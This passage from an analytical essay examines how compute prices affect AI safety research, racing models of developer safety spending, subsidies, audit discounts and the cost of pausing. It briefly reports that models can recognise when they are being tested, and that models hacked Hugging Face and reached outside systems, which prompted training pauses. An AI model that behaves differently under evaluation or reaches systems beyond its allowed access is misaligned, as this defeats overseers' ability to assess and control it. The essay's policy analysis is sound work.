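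Skilled people are scarce too. Chen and colleagues write that human researchers' time still limits progress even on faults that are easy to measure, and they use agents to try to get around this. The best experiment in their study also depended on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that only Anthropic had, so an outside group with the same agent and unlimited chips could not have tried it. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on that early version and brought its score on a set of safety tests to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

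But there is also good evidence that money limits safety research. Mowshowitz has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, choose which organisations to support. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he recalls struggling to find worthy applicants in 2021. By 2025 he saw many good ones growing beyond what the fund could support. These applicants covered much more than technical research, so we can't tell from his account how many needed compute. The Superalignment team is a clearer case because it had skilled staff and access to OpenAI's models but still lacked chips.

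The main constraint on safety researchers depends on their work. Evaluators of unreleased models mainly need access and time. People who study openly available models already have access, so the price of compute matters much more to them, especially if they train models or work with very large ones. Automated research will probably make compute prices matter more to other groups too, because agents that cost $4 an hour make staff less of a constraint on well-defined problems.

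### What a glut would do for small researchers

If rents fell to $1 an hour, $1 million would buy a million GPU-hours, three times as many as at $3. If they fell to the running cost of 43 cents in the earlier illustration, it would buy 2.3 million. Sellers with idle chips would also have more reason to accept small, short orders, such as 64 chips for three weeks. Some of this may have begun in December 2026, when AI start-ups were looking for people to take over servers they had rented and didn't need.

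Funding could shrink at the same time. A glut would probably follow a slump in demand for AI, which would lower the value of shares that many donors own, including the OpenAI Foundation's stake. But if rents fell from $3 to $1 per GPU-hour, funding would have to fall by more than two-thirds before researchers could buy less compute than they did before. If a group spent its whole grant on compute and the grant were cut from $1 million to $500,000, it could still buy 500,000 GPU-hours, 50% more than before. A group that spends most of its money on salaries would be worse off, because salaries would not fall.

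Small groups would benefit most if they kept some money uncommitted. If rents fell to $1 an hour, a group that had locked in three years at $3 would be paying three times the market price. A funder that bought half of its expected hours ahead at $3 would pay an average of $2 an hour if rents fell to $1, and $11.50 if they rose to $20.

Everyone trying to build more capable AI could also buy cheap chips, so safety researchers might not catch up with the systems they study. But they could afford to train their own models from scratch and study how dangerous behaviour develops during training, without asking an AI company for access.

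## Whether dearer compute makes developers spend less on safety

AI companies use the same chips for safety research and for making their models more capable. If the price of a GPU-hour rises, a company will buy fewer hours and may divide them differently between the two. Its systems could become more dangerous if it cuts safety research, or less dangerous if it cuts capability work.

### A model of rivals buying compute

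*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a mathematical model of rival developers racing to build a powerful AI system. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that deprives everyone of the prize. The performance a developer gives up for safety is called its safety tax.

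performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive a developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how quickly results grow with compute. When an exponent is 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the result. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the safety that a given amount of safety compute provides.

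Safety here means the odds against a developer causing a disaster. Odds of nine to one are a 90% chance of no disaster, and if two such developers carry independent risks, the chance that neither causes one is 81%. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the rivals' total performance. With the prize worth 1, each developer maximises:

payoff = chance of no disaster × chance of winning − chance of disaster × its cost − price × compute bought

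### When a higher price makes AI safer

If a developer multiplies the compute it uses for safety and for performance by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). More compute for both makes the system safer if that exponent is positive, because safety then has the higher returns to scale, and less safe if it is negative, because performance gains then create danger faster than safety work removes it. Jensen and colleagues found that among identical rivals, cheaper compute makes disaster less likely only if θ is below α ÷ β.

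Dwarkesh Patel forecasts a tenfold rise in the price of compute. After such a rise, developers competing for a fixed prize would spend roughly as much money as before and get about a tenth of the compute. If α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line between safety falling and rising is θ = 1. If developers cut both uses of compute to a tenth, safety falls to 0.56 times its old level at θ = 0.5 and rises to 1.78 times that level at θ = 1.5.

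They would also change how they divide their compute. Solving the model for two identical developers, with independent risks and no cost of disaster beyond the lost prize, gives:

| After a tenfold price rise | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding disaster | falls from 81% to 73% | rises from 81% to 86% |
| Share of compute spent on safety | rises from 18% to 25% | falls from 22% to 16% |
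| Compute for safety (before = 1) | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Compute for performance (before = 1) | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Developers spend a larger share on safety when their systems are less safe. At θ = 0.5, disaster is more likely, so developers raise the share to a quarter, but the total is so much smaller that this does not offset the added risk. At θ = 1.5, the systems are less capable and easier to keep safe, so developers can cut the share and still run less risk. When the price of compute is changing, the share a company spends on safety is therefore a poor guide to how safe its systems are.

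Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly as the models grew, which suggests that cheaper compute might help. But harmless answers from a chatbot are weak evidence about agents that act on their own. Anthropic concedes in its stock-market filing that its ability to assess its models' safety is limited because they can be aware of being tested, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Researchers have warned that more capable models recognise tests more often. The same tests then give less assurance about a better model, which suggests that θ is above zero, though not that it is above one.

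### Cheaper compute for one developer

A government or cloud company could offer cheap compute to a single developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the recipient can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely when θ is fairly high, because the recipient spends part of it on performance and its rivals may cut corners on safety to keep up. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, warns that a small lead can be especially dangerous for this reason.

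The result for large subsidies depends on the prize being fixed. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold if developers value better performance even without competition. AI companies do, since a better model can earn more from customers, so even a developer with no rivals left would have reason to keep improving its models.

To compare aid for leaders and laggards, the researchers made one developer twice as productive at performance research and halved the price of compute for one or both. With a moderately high θ, subsidising only the leader worked best because it eased the competitive pressure on the leader, whereas helping the laggard narrowed the gap between them. With a still higher θ, helping the leader was better than helping the laggard, but giving no subsidy was better than either. When θ was low and each developer could cause a disaster, helping the laggard could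 be better, because narrowing the gap gave the laggard less reason to neglect safety.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that falling behind drives players towards unsafe choices, so aid to the leader could make its rival more reckless. However, the race was short and simple, and this finding came from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance.

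Helping the more cautious developer can also backfire. Suppose a cautious developer has a 95% chance of causing no disaster and its rival has a 90% chance, so the chance that neither causes one is 85.5%. A subsidy raises the cautious developer's chance to 97%, but the rival cuts corners on safety to keep up and drops to 85%, which lowers the joint chance to about 82.5%. If the rival had received the subsidy instead, it would have faced less pressure, and the cautious developer would have been less willing to cut corners in response.

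Whether it is better to help the more cautious developer depends on why it is cautious. If it thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, helping it is the better choice. If instead it expects to lose twice as much from a disaster as its rival does, helping the rival was better at every θ in one of the researchers' examples. In another, where safety research was ten times as productive and performance research half as productive, helping the cautious developer was better at high values of θ. Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, which a funder would need in order to choose well.

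### Discounts that depend on conduct

In a summary, Jensen concludes that changing the price of compute alone does not look like an especially promising way to improve safety, and prefers conditional subsidies, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit. Such a discount rewards only developers that meet the standard, while an ordinary discount makes performance and safety cheaper by the same proportion.

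Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on compute, and passing the audit would divert $50 million of that from performance. A 10% discount for passing is worth $100 million, so the developer comes out $50 million ahead. But if the audit requires a fixed number of GPU-hours, a tenfold rise in their price raises the cost of passing to $500 million, while the discount on an unchanged budget is still worth $100 million. The developer would then be better off failing. Requiring a share of compute instead would avoid this problem, though that share is a poor measure of how safe the result is.

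Auditors would also need to know which chips are used for safety work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that Anthropic plans its compute as a whole rather than by workload, and that its estimate that 6% of compute goes to safety relies on best-effort labels. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a developer could collect the discount for work it wanted to do anyway.

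The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to independent audits, but it sets no penalties and reserves no compute for safety. A discount on compute could give companies a reason to take such audits seriously, if somebody funds the discount.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also finds that subsidies raise spending on safety, but the regulator has to fund them. The paper models a market in which one company supplies AI to other firms, which bear safety-related costs and will pay more for a safer product. Competition among those firms generally leads the supplier to invest more in safety. Competition therefore need not harm safety when customers suffer from unsafe AI and can tell which models are safer. It protects outsiders much less, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that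 companies have too little incentive to prevent harm to third parties.

### Where the model's assumptions matter

Jensen and colleagues vary the price of compute but hold the prize fixed. This assumption fits a price rise caused by a memory shortage or an export rule. In Patel's forecast, however, compute becomes more expensive because AI earns more. If the price, the prize and the cost of a disaster all rise tenfold, every term in the payoff grows by the same factor and developers make the same choices as before.

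Disaster could become more likely if the prize grows while a developer's own losses from a disaster do not. In the example with θ = 0.5, suppose instead that a developer's loss from a disaster at first equals the value of winning. If the price of compute and the prize then rise tenfold and that loss stays the same, the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 81% to about 74%. Higher earnings would cause that fall, not the higher price of compute.

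The model also reduces safety to the probability of one all-or-nothing disaster. Real failures vary in severity, and most don't stop a developer from winning the prize. A developer that leaks one person's data can still win the race, so it has less reason to prevent the leak than the model implies.

The model also leaves out time. Each developer chooses once, so slower progress does not give safety researchers longer to work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies over an 18-month period of rapid progress in which safety knowledge builds up month by month. Even without dedicated compute, this knowledge grows at half the normal rate. If every company has to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. If all of them follow a common limit on the share of compute used for capability research, the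 period stretches to 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1%.

Gan takes the 75% figure from another group's scenario and says it is not an estimate. The comparison still suggests expensive compute could help by slowing everyone down, even if it also shrinks safety budgets. But Gan assumes compute doubles every six months whatever happens, so the model does not test this.

Regulation would change the result more directly. Jensen and colleagues let developers choose any level of safety, whereas a law could require certain tests before a release. Expensive compute could then not reduce safety work below the legal minimum, although the cost of the tests might stop a start-up. In the 2023 model, no developer can leave the race. But if high prices drove out weaker companies, the rest might race less hard, since Gan finds that each company races harder when it has more competitors.

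Jensen and colleagues could not prove their main results, so they solved the model by computer for many combinations of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held every time. The condition on θ also follows fairly directly from the formulas, so it is better supported than the advice on whom to subsidise.

### The compute cost of pausing

A developer can also make its work safer by pausing it. Idling 100,000 chips for two weeks wastes 33.6 million GPU-hours, worth about $101 million at $3 per GPU-hour and $672 million at $20. If the developer finds equally valuable work for 80% of the chips, the loss drops to about $20 million or $134 million.

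Stopping everything for two weeks would cost far more. Epoch AI reports testimony from OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $1.9 billion every two weeks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic's deals with SpaceX alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, or $1.4 billion every two weeks.

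Under long contracts, a pause saves little money. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz says Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under agreements it can't cancel. It must pay about $252 billion of its commitments, to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, however much compute it uses. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* puts the total at $475 billion. If market rents rose, each idle hour of compute would be worth more to other users, even if the developer's own price were fixed.

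Chips freed by a pause in training need not sit idle. In its filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between research and customers. Customers already want more than it can supply, so the freed chips could serve them immediately, or run safety experiments. Anthropic also warns that some of its infrastructure could prove poorly suited to its needs if they change, so it might not be able to move all of its compute.

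Delaying a release may cost a developer more in lost sales than in idle chips. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about $183 million a day. If a new model would have raised that by 10%, a six-week delay would lose about $770 million in sales. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for those six weeks would waste about $300 million at $3 an hour per chip, or $2 billion at $20.

The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both paused some work in 2026. OpenAI paused one kind of reinforcement-learning training for two weeks after its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Axios reported in August. Anthropic put off training a new base model for more than a month to protect its models from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. It also suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier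 reinforcement-learning tasks after its models reached outside computer systems, UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for over a month* reports.

Anthropic later delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard before training began.

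These explanations concern security and control, and nothing in the reports suggests that the price of compute influenced the decisions. The pauses show that companies will sometimes delay valuable work even while chips are expensive, but it is unclear whether they would have paused longer if compute had been cheaper.

Competition may limit pauses more than the compute bill does. Amodei called six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that such delays could leave it behind its rivals. In Gan's racing model, when one company slows to the pace a common rule would set, the others slow only part of the way, so the first company falls behind and gains only a small part of the benefit.

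*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives more reason to hope that companies will hold back without government help. In its model, two evenly matched companies both pause when their systems are slightly too advanced for current safety methods, but race once their systems are far beyond those methods. Developing AI has no direct cost in the model, so it cannot show whether expensive compute would make such a pause easier to maintain.
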